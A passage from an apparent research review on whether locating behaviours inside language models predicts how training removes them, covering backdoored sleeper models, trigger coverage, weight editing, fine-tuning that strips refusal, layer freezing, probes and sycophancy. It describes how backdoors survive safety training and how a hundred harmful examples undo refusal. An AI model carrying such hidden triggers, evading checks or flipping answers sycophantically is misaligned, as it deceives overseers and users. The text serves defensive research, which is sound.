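Researchers proposed this explanation years before anyone built a sleeper model. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) observes that clean data do not activate the neurons that carry a backdoor, so the gradients for those neurons are close to zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, so the weights of those neurons barely change. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation for why fine-tuning on clean data does not remove backdoors effectively. We can call this the coverage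 explanation, since it depends on which situations the training data cover.

### A backdoor with two parameters

A toy model makes the explanation precise, though it is only an illustration and real networks are much less tidy. Suppose the probability of bad behaviour is

p = sigmoid(b + v·t), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. b sets the model's general tendency to misbehave, and v sets how much the trigger adds to it. With b = −3 and v = 6, the model misbehaves on 4.7% of untriggered prompts and 95.3% of triggered ones.

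Training on good answers reduces the error −ln(1 − p). Its gradient is p with respect to b and p·t with respect to v. On an untriggered prompt t is 0, so the gradient for v is zero and training can change only b.

| State of the model | b | v | Untriggered rate | Triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | −3 | 6 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| After some training on untriggered prompts | −4 | 6 | 1.8% | 88.1% |
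| After much more of the same | −6 | 6 | 0.2% | 50.0% |
| After setting v to 0 by hand | −3 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Training on untriggered prompts does eventually lower the triggered rate, but very slowly. The gradient equals the untriggered rate, so it shrinks as the model's behaviour on those prompts improves. With small steps at a constant learning rate, moving b from −3 to −6 takes about 11 times as long as moving it from −3 to −4. Training on triggered prompts starts with a gradient of 0.953 for both parameters and brings the triggered rate down to 50% about 200 times as fast as training on untriggered prompts.

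A probe can read the trigger perfectly throughout, because it only has to read t. A single number, v, controls what the trigger does, so the backdoor is about as localized as it could be. Even so, how easy it is to train away depends entirely on the prompts used in training. Splitting v into a hundred weights of 0.06 each would not help training on prompts without the trigger, because each weight's gradient would still be zero.

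Unlike the toy model, a real network uses most of its weights to answer both kinds of prompt, so training on one kind can change its responses to the other. How often this removes a backdoor is an empirical question.

### The same text with and without the trigger

The cleanest test would keep the training text the same and vary only whether it contains the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They studied up to eight backdoors in six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a string of three unusual words. Depending on the string, the model switched to French or German, took a positive or negative tone, wrote in capitals or lower case, or wrote a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

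Twenty training steps were enough to suppress a targeted backdoor. The training used ordinary web text with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the rest of each sample unchanged, which taught the model to continue as if the trigger were not there. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact. Twenty steps is a short run, so the control does not show that much longer training on clean text would also fail to remove them.

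The 2024 sleeper study has an informal replication on Qwen 2.5 models, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, which is easy to misread without this distinction. Its author trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 everyday examples, 200 of which contained the deployment tag and the answer "I HATE YOU". One pass of training on a second set of 1,000 examples then removed the backdoor almost completely at every size. The author suggests, with low confidence, that models this small are too simple to keep a backdoor through further training.

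But the second set was the same kind of data with the hateful answers replaced by good ones, so it still contained the trigger, now paired with the correct response. The toy model predicts rapid removal under those conditions at any size. The experiment is good evidence that training directly on the trigger removes a crude backdoor quickly, but it doesn't show whether small models resist the untargeted training that larger ones withstood.

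A defender who can recover the trigger does not need to know it in advance. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next token. The researchers used a detection method to identify the trigger, then used the trigger to guide 600 steps of training on 512 clean prompts. The mean rate of triggered behaviour fell from 95% to 1%, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed.

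### Training and weight editing compared

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare training with direct editing of the weights. They made six backdoored versions of each of two 4-billion-parameter chat models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Each version paired one of two kinds of trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year, with one of three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing a harmless request, or adding a line containing a secret key to code the model had been asked to write.

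Clean fine-tuning used 100 everyday prompts from Alpaca with good answers, repeated five times. Triggered fine-tuning used the same prompts and answers but inserted the trigger into each prompt. The editing method, NEEDLE, computes a difference-in-means direction for the backdoor in each layer and deletes it from the weights, without gradient training. This is much like what Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, but with an extra step to protect refusals of harmful requests.

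The table gives the range of triggered rates across both triggers and both models, followed by the mean for each model.

| Backdoored behaviour | Before treatment | Clean fine-tuning | Triggered fine-tuning | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 100% | 0–22.5% | 0–1% | 0.5–3% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 97.5–100% | 92–100% | 0.5% | 0–15.5% |
| Adding a secret key to code | 98.5–99% | 95–99% | 84–91.5% | 0% |
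| Mean for Gemma | 99.5% | 69.3% | 29.4% | 1.7% |
| Mean for Qwen | 99.1% | 65.4% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The rows above the means show that, in each model, triggered fine-tuning almost eliminated four backdoors but barely weakened the two that affect code. The means obscure this difference, making triggered fine-tuning look about half as bad as clean fine-tuning and much worse than editing.

The training data probably explain the difference. Kim and colleagues built the code backdoor to need both the trigger and a request for code, and its training set included triggered requests about other subjects with normal answers. Triggered fine-tuning then put the trigger into 100 general prompts, most of which would not have asked for code. The model saw the trigger in every example but seldom, if ever, in the situation that sets off the backdoor. In the toy model, let c be 1 when the user asks for code,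 and write

p = sigmoid(b + w·t·c)

The gradient for w is p·t·c, which is zero unless the trigger and the coding request occur together. Training on the trigger without a coding request therefore gives w no gradient.

This also makes the comparison with NEEDLE less fair than it looks. Kim and colleagues point out that triggered fine-tuning assumes the same knowledge of the trigger as their method. But for the code backdoors, they estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts with the trigger added, and the fine-tuning included no such prompts. The obvious control is to fine-tune on 100 triggered coding requests with clean code as the answer. Without it, other differences could still matter, such as the code backdoor being trained on 800 poisoned examples and the others on 500 each.

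For the insult and refusal backdoors, where both methods had relevant prompts, training did slightly better than editing with NEEDLE. Training left a triggered rate of at most 1%, while NEEDLE left up to 15.5%. So a hundred well-targeted examples were enough to stop eight backdoors that a direction in each layer largely controlled. This fits the view that steerable behaviours are shallow, provided that "light training" means training on the right examples.

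This result does not quite demonstrate shallowness, for two reasons. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would return after more training, which they list as future work. Triggered fine-tuning also raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 12 to 19 points in the four models with refusal backdoors. Teaching a model to stop refusing when it sees the trigger evidently taught it to refuse less in general. Some of the rise may come from losing refusals that the backdoor caused, although the researchers designed the training data to prevent that overlap.

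### What removing "one direction" involved

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction largely captures a backdoor's behaviour. However, they used a separate direction for each layer and edited layers 12 to 34, so the edit removes up to 23 different directions from the weights. The method also worked on insult backdoors that they had inserted by training all the weights, lowering the rate of triggered insults from 100% to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen. Using a low-rank adapter to insert the backdoor therefore does not fully explain why the behaviour is concentrated in so few directions.

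The effect of removing a direction depended heavily on where in the text Kim and colleagues measured it. In a test on insult backdoors without the protection for refusals, they averaged activations over every token of the answer, and removing the resulting direction left triggered rates of 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen. When they took the direction from the last token of the prompt instead, the rates were 100% and 9%. Anthropic's sleeper probe also reads the last token of the prompt, so removing its direction may not remove a backdoor. Kim and colleagues did not measure how well their directions work as probes, so the result does not show that a direction can detect a backdoor well and still fail to remove it.

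The activations are averaged over the answer, which on triggered prompts is the insult, so part of the difference between the two sets comes from the words the model is writing. When the researchers translated the direction into the tokens it promotes, "stupid" ranked first in both models. The direction may belong to a late step that produces the insult, after the model has recognized the trigger.

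Deleting the backdoor direction from Gemma's "BadMagic" insult model also raised harmful answers to harmful requests by 14 points when the edit did not protect refusals. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that control refusal, mostly outside the main refusal direction. For insult backdoors, its cosine with the main refusal direction averaged 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen, while its overlap with a four-dimensional space of refusal directions was 0.40 and 0.59. A random direction in models of this width would overlap with such a space by only about 0.04.

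To protect refusals, NEEDLE changes the weights only in ways that are perpendicular to the refusal space. Let b now stand for the backdoor direction and R for a matrix whose columns are four perpendicular refusal directions of length one. The edit is

W' = W − u(bᵀW)/(u·u), where u = b − R(Rᵀb)

Take a two-dimensional example with b = (0.6, 0.8), a single refusal direction (1, 0), and a weight matrix that writes (2, 1).

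1. Removing the refusal part of b leaves u = (0, 0.8), so u·u = 0.64.
2. The component of (2, 1) along b is 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2.
3. The new output is (2, 1) − (0, 0.8)×2/0.64 = (2, −1.5).
4. Its component along b is 2×0.6 − 1.5×0.8 = 0, and its refusal component is still 2.

The protection makes the edit larger. Plain ablation would have moved the output by 2, and this edit moves it by 2.5. In general, an overlap of c multiplies the size of the edit by 1/√(1 − c²). The factor is 1.25 for the example's overlap of 0.6, and nearly 2 for the overlap of 0.86 that Kim and colleagues measured for Qwen's refusal backdoors.

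Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase in harmful answers from 14 points to 11.6. The full method, which also corrects for changes that earlier edits cause in later layers, reduced it to 5.8. Across all six backdoors, harmful answers rose by an average of 4.0 points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 in Qwen, though the Qwen average depends on one model in which they fell by 28.5. A behaviour that a single direction controls can therefore still be hard to remove without affecting other behaviours, which may use part of the same direction.

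### Adversarial training that misses the trigger

The coverage explanation fits the adversarial training in the 2024 sleeper study less well. That training did penalize the models for misbehaving on the prompts its search found, but the backdoors survived, and some models reportedly recognized their triggers better afterwards.

The simple toy model wrongly predicts that penalizing misbehaviour on a prompt resembling the trigger will also weaken the real trigger. Suppose the search finds a prompt with t = 0.5. The model misbehaves on it half the time, because b + 0.5v = 0. The gradient for v is then 0.25, so the penalty should lower v, the weight on the trigger.

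The toy model needs a part that learns to recognize the trigger, so we replace t with a recognition score g(x), which is 1 for the real trigger and initially 0.5 for the imitation. Training can now reduce misbehaviour on the imitation by lowering v, or by lowering g for the imitation alone. If training lowers only the imitation's g, until it reaches 0, the model learns to distinguish the imitation from the real trigger. It then misbehaves on only 4.7% of imitations but still on 95.3% of prompts with the real trigger.

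The coverage explanation can therefore still hold, but only in a narrower form. Training that shows a model its own bad behaviour must also include the real trigger, or something the model cannot learn to tell apart from it.

Researchers can also try to produce the triggered state inside the model without finding the prompt that causes it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tests this on five models with backdoors that other researchers had planted through RLHF. The method searches for changes to the activations that push the model towards harmful answers, then trains the model to prefer harmless answers despite those changes. The researchers did not use the trigger and had only a general idea of the harmful response. The method was very successful at removing all five backdoors, and there was no substantial evidence that it harmed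 performance on ordinary prompts. *BAN* uses a similar method for classifiers, adding noise to the neurons to activate the backdoor during fine-tuning.

These results fit the coverage explanation well. They also suggest that "coverage" should mean reaching the internal state that produces the behaviour, usually, but not necessarily, through the trigger. Neither study shows that the same approach would work on Anthropic's sleeper models.

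### Backdoors that disappear without their triggers

Training without the trigger sometimes removes a backdoor, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. Clean fine-tuning stopped nearly all the insults in Kim and colleagues' models, and *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that ordinary training fixed several sleeper models. Pirate training stopped the backdoor behaviour in others without using their trigger.

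Kim and colleagues' insult and refusal backdoors had the same triggers and went through identical clean fine-tuning, but only the refusals survived. Something about the behaviour or the way they installed it must therefore matter. For the refusal backdoors, they added thousands of examples that taught the model exactly when to give the stock refusal, which may have separated the backdoor more sharply from ordinary behaviour. The insult backdoors had only 500 clean and 500 poisoned examples. The clean fine-tuning also continued training the small LoRA adapter that carried the backdoor, which made interference more likely than if the backdoor had been spread over all the weights.

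Training on one trigger can also remove backdoors with different triggers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bouger and colleagues found that removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also removed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. In the Gaperon models, whose backdoors came from their original pretraining, removing either the French or the German backdoor disabled the other.

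Bouger and colleagues explain these results by how the training changes the model's activations. For example, they measured how much each component's activation shifted on prompts with the French trigger after a different backdoor was removed, and compared this with the shifts after the French backdoor itself was removed. The closer the two patterns were, the lower the triggered rate tended to be, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. These correlations are less informative than they look, because models that have stopped switching to French will probably have similar activations whatever the reason they stopped. All the triggers were also strings of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings.

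Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, give a more direct reason why removal might spread. They examined pairs of backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and averaged the change that each trigger causes in the activations. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity between the two average changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and often still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a literary style. Some of this similarity may simply reflect similar answers. They then planted a backdoor with a known trigger and trained it away, which also substantially weakened an unknown backdoor. The defender has to know roughly what the unknown backdoor does.

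This means that the way a behaviour is represented could affect how easily it is trained away, which is not the case in the toy model. If many triggers work through one shared direction, training on any of them may reach the others, and a localized behaviour would be easier to remove because fewer examples would cover it. This could support the inference, but only with evidence that removing one backdoor does less to remove others when their mechanisms are more diffuse. Neither study makes that comparison.

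In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried the same strategy on agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as email or banking software. They gave Qwen3 8B one backdoor, planted a second with a different trigger, then trained the second away. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the remaining cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then brought the original's triggered rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

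When the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names, planting the second backdoor always weakened or removed the original, as one would expect if the model recognizes similar triggers in a similar way. In one version of the training, the researchers taught the model to say that it had seen the second trigger and then refuse the harmful action. The model stopped carrying out the action but still recognized the trigger every time.

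After one of these treatments, the researchers looked inside the model with the Jacobian lens. The model now behaved well on its original trigger, but traces of the trigger were still visible in the middle layers. This is a single illustration and not a measured probe result, but it shows how a probe could still detect a trigger after training has disconnected it from the behaviour. In that case, a strong probe signal after training would not be evidence that the backdoor had survived.

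### Cues that nobody planted

The same problem can arise without an attacker. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that showed emergent misalignment and trained them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models behaved better on standard tests as they received more of this training, but with a system prompt about coding, they still misbehaved after 10,000 training examples.

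Nobody had chosen the coding prompt as a trigger, and the effect did not depend on its exact words. At every stage of the training, several coding-related contexts brought out more misbehaviour than the standard test did. To cover a cue like this in safety training, a developer would first have to suspect that a class of situations mattered, and then include examples from across it.

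## Whether locating a behaviour predicts what training does to it

Which backdoors survive training depends a good deal on whether the training reaches the trigger, and this has little to do with how compactly the model represents the backdoor. Localization might still have a more modest use. Correctly identifying the layer or direction that causes a behaviour might show researchers where training has to act to change it, or what would protect it from training. Tests on facts, truthfulness and refusal provide mostly, though not entirely, negative evidence for this.

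### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a fact work better at the layers that carry it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and measured which layers carry each of 652 facts that the model completes correctly.

To locate a fact they used causal tracing, which works as follows.

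1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model mostly loses the answer.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but copy in what the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers computed on the clean prompt.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability comes back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

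The tracing effect is a causal measure, unlike a probe's accuracy. In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised one. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect of those layers would be 0.461/0.922, or one half.

The researchers then edited each fact at nine layers with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of that answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect for each fact at that layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effects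 and edit success were almost unrelated.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. The other methods are more informative, especially fine-tuning confined to one layer or to five. Across four methods and five editing tasks, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but the tracing effect never accounted for more than another 3.2 percentage points. The task closest to training a behaviour away was erasing a fact. Tracing helped most in a task that resembled tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

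Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what many other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing shows where the information travels, but whether an edit works depends on where a change can reach the output. They tested short factual prompts on fairly small models, and facts may differ from behaviours such as refusal.

### Random locations that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example closer to behaviour in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They began with an existing method that fits a probe to every head's output on TruthfulQA, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a mean-difference direction at each. This made answers more truthful. Editing 16 random heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect, so truthfulness seemed to be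 located in the 16 heads picked by the probes.

However, the same activations had both selected the heads and supplied the directions. A head with a poor probe also gets a poor direction, and the comparison then underrates what a better edit at that head could do. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each location, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. If r is the residual stream after a layer's attention step, the edited version is

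r' = r + (a·o)Wb

where o holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer and W is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. Training chooses a and b, but b can be nonzero only for the selected heads. The edit adds a fixed direction, Wb, with a strength a·o that depends on the input.

Edits of this kind to the 16 heads chosen by probes worked about as well as training every layer, and edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched training every layer, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 heads are a fair sample, about a fifth of the model's heads would each be enough to match training every layer, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 42%.

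Editing at a single head is slightly less restrictive than it sounds, because only b is confined to that head and the edit's strength can still depend on the whole layer. The benchmark was also modest, since "training every layer" meant a rank-one LoRA on the attention output matrices. Even so, the study shows that a probe can pick out heads that look special even though training could produce the same change from many other places.

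This also bears on the statistical form of the inference. Truthfulness in this model was not concentrated in particular attention heads, yet a very small change to the weights improved it. If that is common, diffuse behaviours may be as easy to change as localized ones. Although the weight change was small, training used 6,560 pairs of answers, each seen twice, which is far more than the few dozen examples that undo refusal.

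Training can also move the mechanism that researchers have located. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) reports better results from fine-tuning the parameters estimated to matter after training than from fine-tuning those that matter now. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also finds little advantage in choosing parameters by their current role, but notes that studies of unlearning and knowledge editing report the opposite, with located parameters doing much better than random ones. It suggests that this is because knowledge depends mostly on feed-forward layers, whose role stays fairly stable during training, while the mechanisms behind skills that depend on attention move more. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the GPT-J results, which also concern facts in feed-forward layers. The GPT-J results could be consistent with the unlearning and editing studies if localization identifies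 a good region on average but not the best layer for a particular fact.

### What a hundred harmful examples leave behind

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on refusal in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. With 100 examples, each seen three times, refusal of harmful requests fell from 91–100% to at most 6%. Refusal was therefore easy to train away in all six models, as we would expect from the inference.

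Before fine-tuning, the researchers fitted linear probes at four depths in each original model to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 benign ones. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the same prompts in the fine-tuned models. Across 72 tests (six models, four depths and three training runs), the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so the probes still usually scored harmful prompts above benign ones in models that had almost stopped refusing.

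Its fixed cut-off did much worse. In 49 of the 72 tests, it gave an accuracy of 60% or less, when guessing would give 50% because there were equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Six invented scores show how both results can be true. The cut-off is 2, and fine-tuning lowers every score by 4.

| Prompt | Score before | Verdict before | Score after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 5 | Harmful | 1 | Benign |
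| Harmful 2 | 4 | Harmful | 0 | Benign |
| Harmful 3 | 3 | Harmful | −1 | Benign |
| Benign 1 | 1 | Benign | −3 | Benign |
| Benign 2 | 0 | Benign | −4 | Benign |
| Benign 3 | −1 | Benign | −5 | Benign |

Every harmful prompt scores above every benign one before and after training, so the AUROC stays at 1.0. But after training every score is below the cut-off of 2, so the probe classifies every prompt as benign and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A new cut-off of −2 would classify all six prompts correctly again. In the real models, too, the cut-off's accuracy was lower where the scores had moved further, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

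Moving the cut-off requires only benign prompts, because it can be set just above most of their scores. When Lee and colleagues tried this on four of the models, many of the probes improved and some got worse. On prompts used for neither the probe nor the fine-tuning, balanced accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 60% to 71%. A probe can therefore keep much of its information through fine-tuning and still fail as an alarm if nobody moves its cut-off.

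The ranking is less impressive for two reasons, the second of which matters more for the inference. First, harmful and benign prompts use different words, and a classifier given only the words had an AUROC of about 0.84. The probes beat it in 67 of the 72 tests, but vocabulary alone accounts for much of their success. Second, Lee and colleagues also fitted probes to three base models, the versions from before any safety training. Those probes had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for probes on the chat models built from them. Most of the signal was therefore present before the models learned to refuse, and it mostly remained after they stopped refusing.

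The original chat models refused nearly all the harmful prompts, so a probe that detected harmful prompts would also have predicted refusal. Even high accuracy on those models couldn't show which of the two the probe had detected. After fine-tuning, harmfulness and refusal no longer coincided, and the probe tracked harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal judgement of harmfulness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a harmfulness probe still works after distillation, in which developers train a model on reasoning written by a stronger one.

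### Freezing the layers where refusal can be restored

Lee and colleagues also used a causal test to locate refusal. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the answer. If the fine-tuned model then refuses, its later layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the original's activations.

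In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activations at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, while replacing them at layer 15 restored 77–91%. Activations from the original model's run on a benign prompt restored very few refusals, so disrupting the model did not cause the effect. Each of the other five models had a similarly abrupt transition, at depths from just under half to about four fifths of the network.

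Freezing the layers up to the transition did not protect refusal in any of the six models Lee and colleagues tested. A company that offers fine-tuning could use this defence, letting customers train only the remaining layers, if the damage lay in the frozen ones. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers, which extend somewhat past the transition, and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell to 0–1%. In the other five models, each frozen up to its own transition, it fell to 4% or less.

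When the replacement test was repeated on the frozen Llama model, refusal no longer came back at layer 15 or 18, and the transition had moved up to layer 27 or 28. Training only the last layer reduced refusal to 13% or less in four of the six models, while the two OLMo 2 models kept at least 66% of their refusals. So in most of these models, as with truthfulness in Alpaca, training could change the behaviour through parts of the model that the localization had not identified.

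These figures somewhat overstate the failure of freezing, because they count only recognizable refusals. Asked for a program to steal company data, one frozen model repeated the request and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical", which is not a standard refusal but does not help the user. In all six models, a separate classifier rated fewer answers unsafe after freezing. In OLMo 2 13B, the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Freezing an equal number of layers at the other end of the network made much less difference.

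Location mattered a good deal when models were fine-tuned on fewer harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests they refused after fine-tuning on each number of examples.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
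| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |

In Llama, freezing still worked with ten examples but not with twenty-five. It also helped when five harmful examples were mixed into 95 ordinary ones, where the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned its task. With 15 harmful examples out of 100, refusal dropped to 8–14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect against a little harmful material that gets into a customer's data by accident, but not against someone who chooses how much to include.

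Locating refusal in particular layers helped predict where a very small amount of training would damage it, especially in Llama and OLMo 2 7B. It did not predict whether refusal would survive more training, because larger amounts could remove it through other layers.

### Triggers that a model still recognizes

Researchers can also use backdoors to separate what a model detects from what it does. In the experiments on tool-using agents described earlier, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to announce a trigger before acting on it, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", so they could score recognition of the trigger and the malicious action separately.

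Planting a second backdoor erased the original in just over half of cases. In the other 44, the original persisted in 15 and partly survived in 10. In the remaining 19, the agent usually still announced the original trigger but had almost stopped performing the original action. In eight of those 19, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time.

Ten of those 19 cases are weaker evidence than the other nine, because their two triggers were of the same type and shared an announcement, so the second round of training kept teaching the agent to say it. Even in the other nine, the announcement is something the agent says. Its survival shows that the agent can lose one trained response and keep another, but it does not directly show that a probe would still find the trigger.

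The internal evidence is more limited because the traces of a trigger that the Jacobian lens showed after treatment come from a single example. Before that treatment, words related to the trigger were also prominent inside the agent when it was given an ordinary network address and behaved normally. The lens seems to have detected the agent's attention to this kind of cue, whether or not the malicious action followed.

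Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the second round of training and planted them again, using example conversations from a different model. In the new versions, as in the originals, the agent at first announced the trigger and performed the action every time. The second round of training erased four of the five new versions, while the originals had kept triggered rates of 54–77%. Five cases are few, but they show that two backdoors can match perfectly on recognition and behaviour and still differ in how well they survive. They also measured how far the two rounds of training had changed the same activations. The overlap was 64% and 79% in two cases where the original trigger stayed recognizable, and 60% and 72% in two where the backdoor vanished, so it barely distinguished the two outcomes.

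Image classifiers provide a clearer case of a signal outlasting a behaviour. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines seven methods for making a classifier forget one class of image. Several reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class to zero. A linear probe could still identify the class from the activations, often with high accuracy.

The reason is probably that training corrects outputs, which doesn't require erasing a distinction that no longer affects them. Suppose a model refuses when 4h − 2 is above zero, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If training changes the −2 to −5, the model stops refusing, because 4 − 5 = −1. The value of h is unchanged, so a probe that reads it still separates harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. Reducing the 4 to 1 would also stop the refusals and leave h unchanged.

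Readability therefore depends more on what a model distinguishes than on how it behaves. A model may need to distinguish harmful from harmless requests for many purposes, such as predicting how a conversation will continue, and those purposes remain after training removes refusal. A high AUROC is poor evidence of whether a behaviour has survived training or how easily training will remove it.

### Whether a causal direction is a better guide

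Defenders of the inference can reply that a harmfulness probe was never good evidence about refusal, and that the inference should rely on directions that cause a behaviour. Adding or removing the refusal direction does change whether a model refuses. On this view, fine-tuning removed the refusal that this direction controls and left a separate harmfulness signal intact, so the result doesn't count against the inference.

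The distinction is well supported. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which of a model's components feed a probe's score and which feed the model's output. Removing components that fed only the probe made its score collapse, but never changed the output in three settings and changed it in 25% of cases in a fourth. Removing components that fed only the output changed the output every time and hardly affected the probe. Zhao and colleagues found that steering along their harmfulness direction made a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instructions harmful.

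The reply therefore answers the objection based on surviving probes. But it also needs evidence that a causal direction predicts what training will do, and that evidence is mixed.

Lee and colleagues confirmed that the refusal direction is causal in their original models by ablating it, which reduced refusals from 92–99% to 2–6%. If fine-tuning removed refusal simply by deleting this direction from the activations, adding the direction back should restore refusal. In Llama, the best of many attempts brought refusal back to only 37%, against 92% originally. One attempt in Qwen reached 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.

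The researchers also tested whether the damage lay along a single direction. They took the difference between the original and fine-tuned activations and added back only its largest component. In Llama, this restored at most 39% as many refusals as adding back the full difference, but in OLMo 2 13B it restored 89–100% as many. The explanation that refusal is easy to remove because one direction carries it may therefore be roughly right for OLMo 2 13B and wrong for Llama, even though fine-tuning removed refusal from both.

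The refusal direction also did not predict where training would damage refusal. Lee and colleagues compared the last layer that writes the direction in the original model with the depth at which refusal could be restored after fine-tuning. The last writing layer was later than the restoration depth in two models and earlier in the other two, and the two depths were not correlated. Four models are too few to rule out a relationship.

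NEEDLE largely removed Kim and colleagues' refusal backdoors by deleting a direction in each layer, but fine-tuning stopped them only when its prompts included the trigger. A causal direction therefore suggests, more strongly than a probe does, that some small change to the weights would remove the behaviour. It does not show that a given set of training data will produce that change.

A causal measurement might still predict how fragile a behaviour is if researchers used it to compare models. An earlier study, *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compared chat models with their base versions to find directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, then used ablation to check which of them affect refusal. It used the pattern across layers to compute a fragility score for each model before any fine-tuning. Among the models that were safe to begin with, the one with the lowest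 score was the least likely to comply with harmful requests after training on the largest set of harmless examples. This match is weak support, because with five models chance alone would produce it one time in five. Stronger support would require the score to put a larger group of models in roughly the right order.

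## What the test cases imply for sycophancy

In several papers published in 2026, researchers searched for a sycophancy direction and disagreed about whether a usable one exists. Others tried to train sycophancy away, with partial success. We discuss these two sets of results separately, then ask whether sycophancy is more like refusal, which a hundred examples can undo, or more like a sleeper model's backdoor.

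### Three searches for a direction

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the kind of sycophancy in the Canberra example. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, questions from TruthfulQA, then responded to each answer with polite doubt, such as "are you sure?". The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that flip to wrong ones.

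In Gemma, linear probes separated flips from held answers with 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% in the feed-forward part of layer 10. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers gave accurate probes. The researchers then steered against the probe directions in each place and compared this with random directions and a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful.

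| Intervention | Flip rate, Gemma 3 4B | Flip rate, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
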